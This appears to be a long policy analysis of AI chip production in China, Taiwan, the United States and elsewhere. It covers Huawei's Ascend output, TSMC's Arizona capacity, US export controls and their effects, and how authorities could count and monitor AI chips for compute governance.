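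Epoch AI makes a rough calculation for 2030 using optimistic assumptions about China. It assumes that by the end of 2030 Chinese companies will be starting 2 million memory wafers a month and using 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's output would be 6 to 9% of Nvidia's. Doubling in two years would be slow by recent standards, because Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

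Huawei's main hope of catching up in performance is LogicFolding, a method of stacking logic dies that would fit more transistors in the same area without better lithography machines. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans to bring the method to the Ascend line in 2030. Large dies are much harder to stack, because both dies in a pair have to work and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a phone die with a yield of 70% gives a working pair about half the time. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die has a yield of 12%, and 1 to 2% of pairs would work. Testing the dies before stacking them would help, but the yield of each large die would still be low. Nvidia is expected to start stacking its own, denser logic in 2028.

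### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Satellite images offer evidence that doesn't depend on sales reports or customs forms. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a large AI data centre that Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land, onward.

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI identifies the cooling towers in satellite images and estimates their capacity. It then uses the power consumption of the chips that Huawei probably installed to work out their computing power:

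computing power = power for the computers × computing power per watt

The images also help show when each building opened. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so only a spinning fan leaves a coloured blur. Epoch AI also looks for parked cars, cranes and water vapour above the cooling towers. It judged that one building wasn't yet running at full capacity in March 2026, because a crane still stood over it and its cooling towers gave off no visible vapour, but its fans were turning by May.

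| Date | Buildings in operation | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Epoch AI can't see which chips are in the existing buildings, so it assumes they are 910Bs and 910Cs. A different mix would change the result. The figure for 2028 also depends on a report that the fifth building can hold 100,000 accelerators. Epoch AI assumes these will be Ascend 950DTs, each equivalent to half an H100, and counts only 76% of them, the reported share of racks in use in the area. This gives the building about 38,000 H100-equivalents.

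The result is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei made Ascend chips equivalent to about 710,000 H100s in 2024 and 2025. Horinger's 81,000 would be about 11% of that, a believable share for one very large site. But satellite images of a single site can't confirm the total, because most of Huawei's chips must be elsewhere.

Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. That implies Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the Ascends Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

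### How many GPUs Phoenix could supply

A similar calculation gives an upper bound for TSMC's fab in Arizona. Each Blackwell GPU has two dies, and a wafer has room for about 60, so the number of GPUs a year is

N = W × 12 × 60 × Y ÷ 2

where W is the number of Blackwell wafers a month and Y is the yield.

TSMC doesn't publish W. When it announced the fab in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month. The estimates here assume that the working fab reached that capacity. *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars* (2026), an unattributed web page, projects an 80% rise in Arizona's output in 2026, but it isn't clear from what level.

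If the Phoenix fab made only Nvidia dies, at a 67% yield, it could produce enough for 4.8 million GPUs a year, or 82% of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026. At the same yield, making all 5.9 million chips would take about 24,500 wafers a month if every chip had two Blackwell-sized dies.

Nvidia shares the Phoenix fab with Apple. Based on a rough estimate from its order, Apple uses 7,000 to 14,000 wafers a month, which would leave 6,000 to 13,000 for everyone else. The table shows what share of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips Phoenix could make at different yields.

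| Blackwell wafers a month | 50% yield | 67% yield | 85% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| 13,000 | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| 20,000 (the whole fab) | 61% | 82% | 104% |

The result depends more on Nvidia's allocation than on the yield. At 67%, every thousand wafers a month adds about 4 percentage points.

All these figures are too high for 2026, because they assume a full year at a constant rate. TSMC unveiled the first Blackwell wafer made in Phoenix only in October 2025 and then had to increase production, and packaging and testing add months before a GPU is ready. Nvidia's shipments also include Rubins, which the Phoenix fab can't make. The average Nvidia chip in Epoch AI's estimate has the computing power of 3.9 H100s, compared with 2.3 for a B200, so Rubins must be a substantial part of the total.

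If Apple's order is large, a reasonable upper bound is therefore a share of around a quarter, from 6,000 wafers a month. The bound would be higher if Apple's chips are small, and the true share could easily be below 10%. But even 2,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield would be enough for 360,000 GPUs, with about as much computing power as all of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips.

To count only GPUs finished without leaving the United States, the calculation must also multiply by the share of dies that American plants package. That share is zero in 2026, so the result is zero for every row in the table and will stay zero until the planned American packaging plants open.

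### Japan, South Korea and Europe

Japan and Europe are not yet known to produce frontier AI chips. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, uses 12nm and older processes to make chips mainly for cars, cameras and industrial products. The foundry Rapidus made working 2nm test transistors in 2025 and planned to start volume production in 2027, but it has no record of mass production and will need time to reach good yields on large dies.

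TSMC and three European companies are building a fab in Dresden, also for 12nm and older processes. Europe's most advanced fab is Intel's in Ireland, which makes CPUs. Forecasts of a growing Japanese or European share of "advanced" wafers are therefore little guide to AI chip production unless a designer has booked those wafers for AI chips.

South Korea contributes much more, mainly by making memory, though Samsung can also make advanced logic chips. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia needs about 47 million stacks in 2026, most of them from SK Hynix and Samsung. Losing South Korea's output would stop production of most AI chips almost as surely as losing Taiwan's.

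Japan and Europe also supply materials and machines that TSMC can't do without. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents and found that governments tend to name end products, such as language models, and overlook materials, packaging and networking hardware.

### The total outside Taiwan

An estimate of China's total output must also count chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. In IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, all the companies except Nvidia shipped 2.3 times as many chips as Huawei alone. China would produce about 2 million H100-equivalents if this ratio held all year, the other designers' chips were as powerful as the average Ascend, and Chinese fabs made all the chips. This estimate is generous, since some of the chips contain foreign dies and IDC's "others" may include foreign companies.

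| Output in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Relative to Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia chips | 23 million | 100% |
| Blackwell GPUs with dies from Phoenix, at 6,000 wafers a month | up to 3.3 million | 14% |
| All Chinese chips, generous estimate | 2 million | 9% |
| Huawei's Ascends | 880,000 | 4% |
| Nvidia GPUs finished in the United States | 0 | 0% |

The Phoenix dies are 25% of Nvidia's total by number of chips but only 14% by computing power, because the average Nvidia chip is more powerful than a Blackwell.

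The world total is larger than Nvidia's. Google's TPUs added about 3 million H100-equivalents in the second and third quarters alone. Including them, China's 2 million would be about 7% of the total, and including chips from Amazon, AMD and others would reduce that share further.

### What a Taiwan supply shock would do

Taiwan's share of AI chip production doesn't determine which country would suffer most if supplies stopped. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a model of supply shocks to chips of all kinds, including a loss of supply from Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's summary, China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States.

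The model uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. They make it possible to trace indirect purchases. A carmaker may buy few chips itself, for example, but its brake controllers contain chips, and so do the machines that make the controllers. If A is the table of purchases per dollar of output, then

total requirements = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers what an industry buys directly, the second what its suppliers buy, and so on.

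China's economy is plausibly more exposed to a disruption in Taiwan than the American economy, because Chinese factories put huge numbers of chips into phones, computers and appliances. But the American AI industry depends on Taiwan for almost all its chips, while export controls have already forced Chinese companies to develop alternatives. A disruption could therefore do more damage to China's economy while the United States lost more AI computing power.

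Input-output models also usually assume that industries can't change suppliers or use fewer chips. This is reasonable for the first few months but less so later. Bloomberg's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* instead uses a model in which prices and trade adjust, and adds estimates of sanctions and financial panic. It still describes other countries' ability to replace Taiwan's chips as a key uncertainty.

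Other estimates cover much more than chips. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates on its Vision of Humanity website that a Chinese blockade would cost 2.8% of world output in the first year, with losses of about 7% for China and nearly 40% for Taiwan. These losses aren't comparable with Epoch AI's ratio, which concerns chip supplies. Oxford Economics' *Measuring cross-country exposure to China-Taiwan tensions* ranks technologically advanced economies and Taiwan's neighbours as the most vulnerable. It finds that the United States has limited the rise in its trade exposure by trading less with China and encouraging chipmakers to build at home.

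New American fabs are still exposed to risk from China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. Even a small share can matter a lot if there is no other supplier. Europe is vulnerable too, and *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) recommends that the EU and Taiwan set up early warning and stockpiling arrangements.

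### Would moving fabs abroad make Taiwan less safe?

Many people in Taiwan and elsewhere believe that Taiwan's chip industry helps protect it. According to this "silicon shield" argument, China hesitates to attack because a war would cut off chips that its own economy needs, and the United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too. If TSMC moves production to Arizona, the United States has less reason to defend Taiwan, and a future president might decide that doing so was no longer worth a war.

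The production figures suggest this hasn't happened yet, because Arizona's dies still need packaging in Taiwan. The packaging plants planned for 2028 and after will therefore matter more to the argument than another wafer fab. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He was more worried that Taiwan might spend too little on its defence.

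Export controls may be weakening the shield's effect on China. Lawfare notes that the United States has increasingly cut China off from Taiwan's most advanced chips. China has less to lose if factories that can't sell to it are destroyed, and it might even gain if its rivals lost their supply. But the controls cover only a small part of what Taiwan makes. China still buys large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips, and Epoch AI's model suggests that losing them would hurt it. If the shield deters China at all, it probably does so more through chips for phones, cars and appliances than through AI chips, so moving Blackwell production to Phoenix makes little difference to that deterrence.

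Others object to the shield itself. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) warns Americans that Taiwan's chips could become a trap for their own country. From that point of view, one advantage of the Arizona fabs is that they reduce American dependence on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* concludes nearly the opposite, recommending that Washington use its dependence to make the business case, at home and in Beijing, for Taiwan's stability.

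A more basic doubt is whether economic losses would deter China's leaders, who regard Taiwan as a political question. A loss of 7% of output is enormous, but governments have accepted heavy losses for territory before. The shield is probably one of several influences on their decision, along with the military balance and how they expect the United States to respond.

Taiwan's government is trying to expand abroad without giving up its central position, and its report *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) has a chapter titled *Global Expansion, Taiwan at the Core*. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes how each side's precautions affect the others: China tries to escape its dependence on Taiwan, the United States brings production home while relying on the island more than ever, and Taiwan works to remain indispensable. Taiwan may be in the most danger if China and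 the United States both succeed, since each would then lose less from a war. On current plans, they are unlikely to both succeed before the 2030s.

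## Whether export controls slow or speed up domestic chipmaking

The United States restricts China's access to finished AI chips, to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and to the tools for making both. Critics, including Nvidia, argue that these controls backfire, because a country that can't buy the best chips will learn to make its own. The effect depends partly on what is restricted. Banning GPU sales to China gives Huawei more customers, but banning sales of memory or tools makes it harder for Huawei to supply them.

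### American controls in December 2026

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its rule on Nvidia's H200. Until then, officials presumed that they would refuse any application to export the chip to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they decide case by case if a chip falls below two limits: a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With 8-bit numbers:

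- H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800
- B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

The H200 therefore qualifies, but the B200 doesn't. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders and that China and Macau will get at most half as many of the chips as American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first and pay a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

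In November the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened a different rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which had been legal. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American companies there. It also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved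 designer isn't a restricted AI chip.

The HBM controls date from December 2024 and apply to memory sold on its own. Patel and colleagues describe them as covering everything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation. The H200 contains the newer HBM3E, so buying a licensed H200 also gives China legal access to memory it can't buy separately.

Tool controls depend on allies, because ASML is Dutch and several other toolmakers are Japanese. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Netherlands and Japan often matched new American rules six months late or not at all, and that neither country controlled re-exports through third countries. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress had not passed as of 4 December, would press both countries to match American rules. It covers immersion DUV machines (the most advanced kind without EUV) and support for machines already in China, and gives allies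 150 days to comply, according to *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) in EconoTimes. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet.

### What China has done in return

China has responded to the relaxed H200 rule by restricting imports. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that Beijing had begun to let some in. Each approved company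 reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference.

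On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong came from those sales, they would have cost only $4,000 each, which isn't believable. Kessler's statement makes it unlikely that many arrived before July, so either Nvidia recorded most of the sales elsewhere or the 600,000 figure is too high.

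China has its own export controls but has suspended several of them during trade talks. Its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China has also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities by two months from 10 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The United States has suspended a rule that would extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates until 10 January, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). All three suspensions end in January, so the controls on both sides could soon change.

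### The argument that controls defeat themselves

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, was the best-known critic of the chip controls. In April he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported his 2025 warning that "China is right behind us". ASML similarly argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese chipmaking equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

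The US government has accepted part of this reasoning. When it relaxed the H200 rule, Kessler said controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

For chips, the argument has three premises:

1. Without controls, Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips.
2. Because of the controls, they spend the money on Chinese chips instead.
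3. This spending gives China chipmaking ability that it would not otherwise have.

Nvidia and ASML both want to sell to China, which is a reason to check the premises carefully. China provides about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

### Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips

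There is strong evidence for the first premise, that Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before the controls. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware.

Chinese demand for Nvidia chips is still high. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The companies want this workstation card because it is among the best Nvidia products they can still buy freely. They ordered twice as many cards as the number of Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Nvidia reportedly told partners that they might get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for, so some buyers may have inflated their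 orders. Prices are stronger evidence of demand. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

But Chinese companies can't decide alone. In January David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on Nvidia's better ones. If so, removing the American controls would bring back only part of Nvidia's old market. But Beijing might have been more open to imports if Washington had never restricted them, because past cut-offs are a good reason to distrust a supplier.

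### Where the money goes

The second premise is only partly true. Some of the money that Chinese companies can't spend on Nvidia's best chips goes to Huawei and its Chinese rivals, but some goes to weaker Nvidia cards, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centres.

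The November rule will make renting harder. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecasts that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, even $44 billion would buy 2.2 million Ascend 950DTs. That is well above Huawei's total output for 2026, so the company could not meet that much new demand quickly.

In any year, the number of chips that Huawei can sell is

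Q = min(D, S)

where D is the number that customers want at the current price and S is the number that Huawei can make. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales raise D, while restrictions on memory and tools lower S. Huawei can't keep up with orders even after raising its prices, so D is clearly larger than S. Another order from Alibaba therefore makes the queue longer or the price higher, but doesn't produce another chip this year.

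Higher prices can still increase output later. Huawei can spend the extra profit on fabs, memory and engineers, and its suppliers can borrow more easily when they have guaranteed customers. The chip controls probably help Chinese production in this way, but only as far as money can overcome the shortage of tools.

### Would China have built the industry anyway?

The third premise is the most doubtful. China's 2017 AI plan already listed hardware as a weakness, and the government has since put large sums into the chip industry. Huawei released the Ascend 910A in 2019, three years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

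Export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from buying ordinary computer memory (DRAM) from Samsung and SK Hynix, yet the Chinese memory maker CXMT has grown quickly. Patel and colleagues expected it to make just under 15% of the world's DRAM in 2026. They credit strong Chinese engineering, staff hired from foreign rivals, and American and Japanese toolmakers, which taught CXMT parts of the process. CXMT did not need a closed market to grow, but access to foreign tools and know-how helped it a great deal.

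Evidence also suggests that some controls sped up investment. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022, and by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer, spending $7.3 billion a year. But Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, which gave it a strong reason to build fabs whether or not its customers could buy Nvidia GPUs.

Advance notice of controls can also encourage stockpiling. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese chipmakers ordering years' worth of equipment before foreign governments could match new American rules. These early purchases add to Chinese capacity for a while, but there would be fewer of them if allies acted together and quickly.

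Huang's argument is most convincing for software. Nvidia's customers have to rewrite their programs if they switch to Huawei, whereas CXMT's customers didn't have to because memory chips are largely interchangeable. When Nvidia's customers could buy all the chips they wanted, few had a reason to put up with Huawei's unreliable software. Now many of them use it and report its faults, and Huawei sends engineers to help them adapt their programs. A shortage of HBM limits how many people can use the software, but doesn't stop it from improving.

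### Four kinds of control

The United States and its allies restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign foundries as well as their purchases of chips, memory and tools. The foundry restrictions can reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips while creating business for Chinese fabs. For example, the Chinese company Biren introduced its BR100 in 2022, when it was allegedly the fastest AI chip on the market, but never sold it in large numbers because the restrictions stopped TSMC from making it. The restrictions also made Biren a potential customer for SMIC, a Chinese foundry.

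| Control | Immediate effect on Chinese AI chip output | Possible later effect |
|---|---|---|
| On buying Nvidia chips | Little, because Huawei already sells all it can make | More money for expansion and better software |
| On using TSMC | Fewer and weaker chips | More orders and experience for SMIC |
| On buying HBM | Fewer finished chips | Guaranteed customers for CXMT's HBM |
| On buying tools | Lower yields and slower expansion | Guaranteed customers for Chinese toolmakers |

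ASML's warning is about the last effect in the table. A Chinese fab has little reason to buy an inferior Chinese lithography machine while ASML's are available, so a ban would give Chinese toolmakers customers and a chance to learn. But it would also hurt SMIC and CXMT immediately, and China is unlikely to have an advanced machine of its own before 2030. The MATCH Act could therefore slow Chinese chipmaking for the rest of the decade and still leave China with a stronger tool industry afterwards.

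### Ascend production with unrestricted HBM

The estimate that best supports the memory controls comes from Patel and colleagues. In September 2025 they calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every logic die that Chinese fabs could produce, compared with about 300,000 under the controls.

The lower figure proved too pessimistic, and the higher one is a ceiling based on logic capacity. At the illustrative 26% yield used earlier, a wafer gives about 21 working dies of the 910C's size. Five million chips need 10 million dies, or about 40,000 wafers a month, which is two thirds of SMIC's expected advanced capacity. To make that many, SMIC would have had to turn away many of its phone customers.

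To make 5 million chips, Huawei would also have needed 40 million stacks of HBM, nearly as many as the roughly 47 million that Nvidia needs in 2026. HBM is in short supply worldwide, so Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia and Google to buy that many. But half as many would still have been enough for 2.5 million chips, more than three times the 750,000 Ascends with HBM that Huawei is expected to make this year. The memory controls have therefore probably deprived China of a lot of computing power, even if 5 million chips is unrealistic.

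Beijing's requests suggest the same. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or TSMC.

### Three million H200s

*China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the most detailed case for keeping the chip controls. McGuire wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations in response to President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

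The arithmetic is easy to check. Each H200 is one H100-equivalent, so the exports would add 3 million. In McGuire's more aggressive scenario for Huawei, the company makes 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s in 2026, then 4 million 950s in 2027. Using ratings of 0.8 for the 910C and 0.5 for the 950:

- 2026: 1 million × 0.8 + 1 million × 0.5 = 1.3 million H100-equivalents
- 2027: 4 million × 0.5 = 2 million H100-equivalents

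Both totals are below 3 million. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's actual output for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is lower than in this scenario. McGuire's lower scenario, with half as many chips, gives 650,000.

McGuire's weakest assumption is that Nvidia would export 3 million H200s to China. He wrote before seeing the January rule, which caps exports so that Nvidia could send that many only if American customers had received 6 million H200s. By his figures, Nvidia made 4.5 million chips of all kinds in 2025, and only about a fifth were from the H200's generation. Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. If each could buy 100,000 chips, the total would be 1 million, and Beijing has let in far fewer than that.

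Even one million H200s would provide more computing power than all of Huawei's Ascends in 2026, and the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong would provide about two thirds as much as those Ascends. The H200 is also better for training than its rating suggests. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C achieved only 60% of the performance of an H100.

Huawei has also moved faster than McGuire expected. He expected the Ascend 960, its first chip to outperform the H200, at the end of 2027, but Huawei now plans to have a version ready in the first quarter. The earlier date affects his comparison of individual chips more than his forecast of total computing power.

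McGuire also argued that China's refusal to import the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get a better one. Beijing has since restricted imports of the H200 too, although it is over six times as powerful as the H20. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell chips, but a real preference for domestic chips now looks more likely than it did in 2025.

A more basic objection is that the comparison doesn't address Huang's argument. McGuire estimates how much computing power China would gain from imports, while Huang is concerned with how good Chinese chipmakers will become without competition from Nvidia. Both could be right, because exports might give Chinese AI developers a large boost in 2026 and still leave Huawei weaker in 2030. In that case, anyone who thinks the next two or three years of AI development are decisive should favour the controls, while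 greater concern about the 2030s would strengthen the case for selling.

That trade-off exists only if H200 sales would take customers from Huawei. As long as Huawei has more orders than it can fill, H200s would mostly add to China's total supply of AI chips. The case for selling becomes stronger if Chinese production catches up with demand, because each Nvidia chip would then be more likely to replace a Chinese one.

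### Evidence that would separate the two views

Several developments in the next few years could show whether customers or supplies limit Chinese production.

| Observation | Supports "controls slow production" | Supports "controls speed it up" |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output after its foreign HBM runs out | It falls or stalls despite full order books | It keeps growing with CXMT's memory |
| Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong | Huawei still sells every chip at the same price | Huawei cuts prices or has unsold chips |
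| Foreign computing power becomes harder to rent | Ascend prices rise but output doesn't | Output rises after a year or two |
| Allies stop servicing DUV machines | SMIC's output falls for years | Chinese machines soon replace them |
| Washington lifts its chip controls for good | Beijing keeps its import limits | Chinese companies return to Nvidia and Huawei invests less |

The first test should come soonest, probably in 2027. Growth in Ascend production that year would be ambiguous if it came from smuggled HBM or from making more chips with slower memory, so tearing down the new chips would matter as much as counting them. The controls' effect on Chinese industry would take longer to judge than their effect on Chinese output. CXMT might make too little HBM for Huawei in 2027 and still be years ahead of where it would have been if Samsung had been free to sell to China.

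## Counting and monitoring AI chips when more makers build their own

Compute governance means using control over AI chips, or knowledge of them, to influence how people develop and use AI. Export controls are its best-known form. It could also include safety conditions for anyone who trains a very large model, or a treaty that limits each country's computing power. All of these depend on knowing roughly how many AI chips there are and who has them.

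Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard early case for the approach. In outline:

1. The most capable AI models need thousands of specialised chips.
2. Chips are physical objects, so an authority can count them and keep them out of people's hands. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy.
3. Only a few companies can make the chips.
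4. An authority that can inspect or direct those companies can therefore find out who has computing power and attach conditions to it.

Sastry and colleagues suggested measures including an international chip registry and compulsory reporting by cloud companies. They warned that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, or give too much power to whoever runs it. They also warned that better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, and that controls give countries a reason to build separate supply chains.

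Later work has focused on how to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, which makes each site harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Seven would send inspectors to data centres, but only three would inspect chip factories. Omitting factory inspections matters little while TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, but it would matter much more if AI companies and rival states had their own factories.

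### Who would know about each kind of chip

The argument holds only if there are few chipmakers and they answer to the authority that wants the information. The spread of in-house and domestic chips affects these conditions differently.

| Chip | Who has production figures | Who could demand them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU made by TSMC | Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers | The United States, Taiwan and, for memory, South Korea |
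| In-house chip made by TSMC, such as Google's TPU | The AI company, its design partner, TSMC and the memory makers | The same governments |
| Chip from an AI company's own American fab | The AI company; its suppliers know only what they sold it | The United States |
| Chip made in China, such as the Ascend 950 | The designer, SMIC and the memory makers | China |

An in-house chip may never be sold, in which case it leaves no price list, reseller or customer invoice. The missing records mostly affect outside researchers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) had little data on TPUs because Google used them internally and disclosed little about their locations. A government could still get the number of chips made from TSMC, Broadcom or the memory makers. But it couldn't have the seller check the buyer, because they are the same company.

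A foundry's production count also doesn't show who ends up with the chips. TSMC must have known how many Ascend dies it was making, but Huawei still obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of US export controls.

A fab like the planned Terafab would remove the outside foundry, so only the AI company being monitored would have complete production records. ASML and other toolmakers could say which machines they had delivered, but that would give only an upper limit on output. But a fab in Texas would be under American law, so the US government could demand its records or send inspectors without Taiwan's help. The US government might therefore know as much as before, while other governments would know less.

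Chips made in a rival state's fabs are the hardest to count and monitor. The United States can't order SMIC to report its output, and estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. Outsiders also lose a source of useful records whenever China replaces a foreign supplier. Samsung knows how much HBM it sold to Chinese customers, but CXMT has no reason to tell foreigners how much it makes.

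Chinese factories account for about 7% of the world's new AI computing power in 2026, by a generous estimate, so the supply chain is still highly concentrated. But that share is about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the world's largest AI data centre contains. The concentration is therefore good evidence that an authority could track most chips, but weaker evidence that nobody could build a powerful system with the rest.

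### How many chips outsiders can find now

Public information about the location of AI chips is poor. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, lists of supercomputers and other public sources. They estimated that it covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. It covered the largest systems better, including about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

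Researchers can trace many more chips through sales and financial records. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to a particular company, but had identified the data centres for only 15%. Of the 4.5 million chips not attributed to a particular company, 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The attributions are estimates based on revenue and spending, not serial numbers, but the gap between 78% and 15% supports following the supply chain.

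Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), by combining two calculations. One uses indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate channels, and gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, and gives 700,000.

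The main reason for the wide range is that nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected:

total smuggled = amount in detected cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

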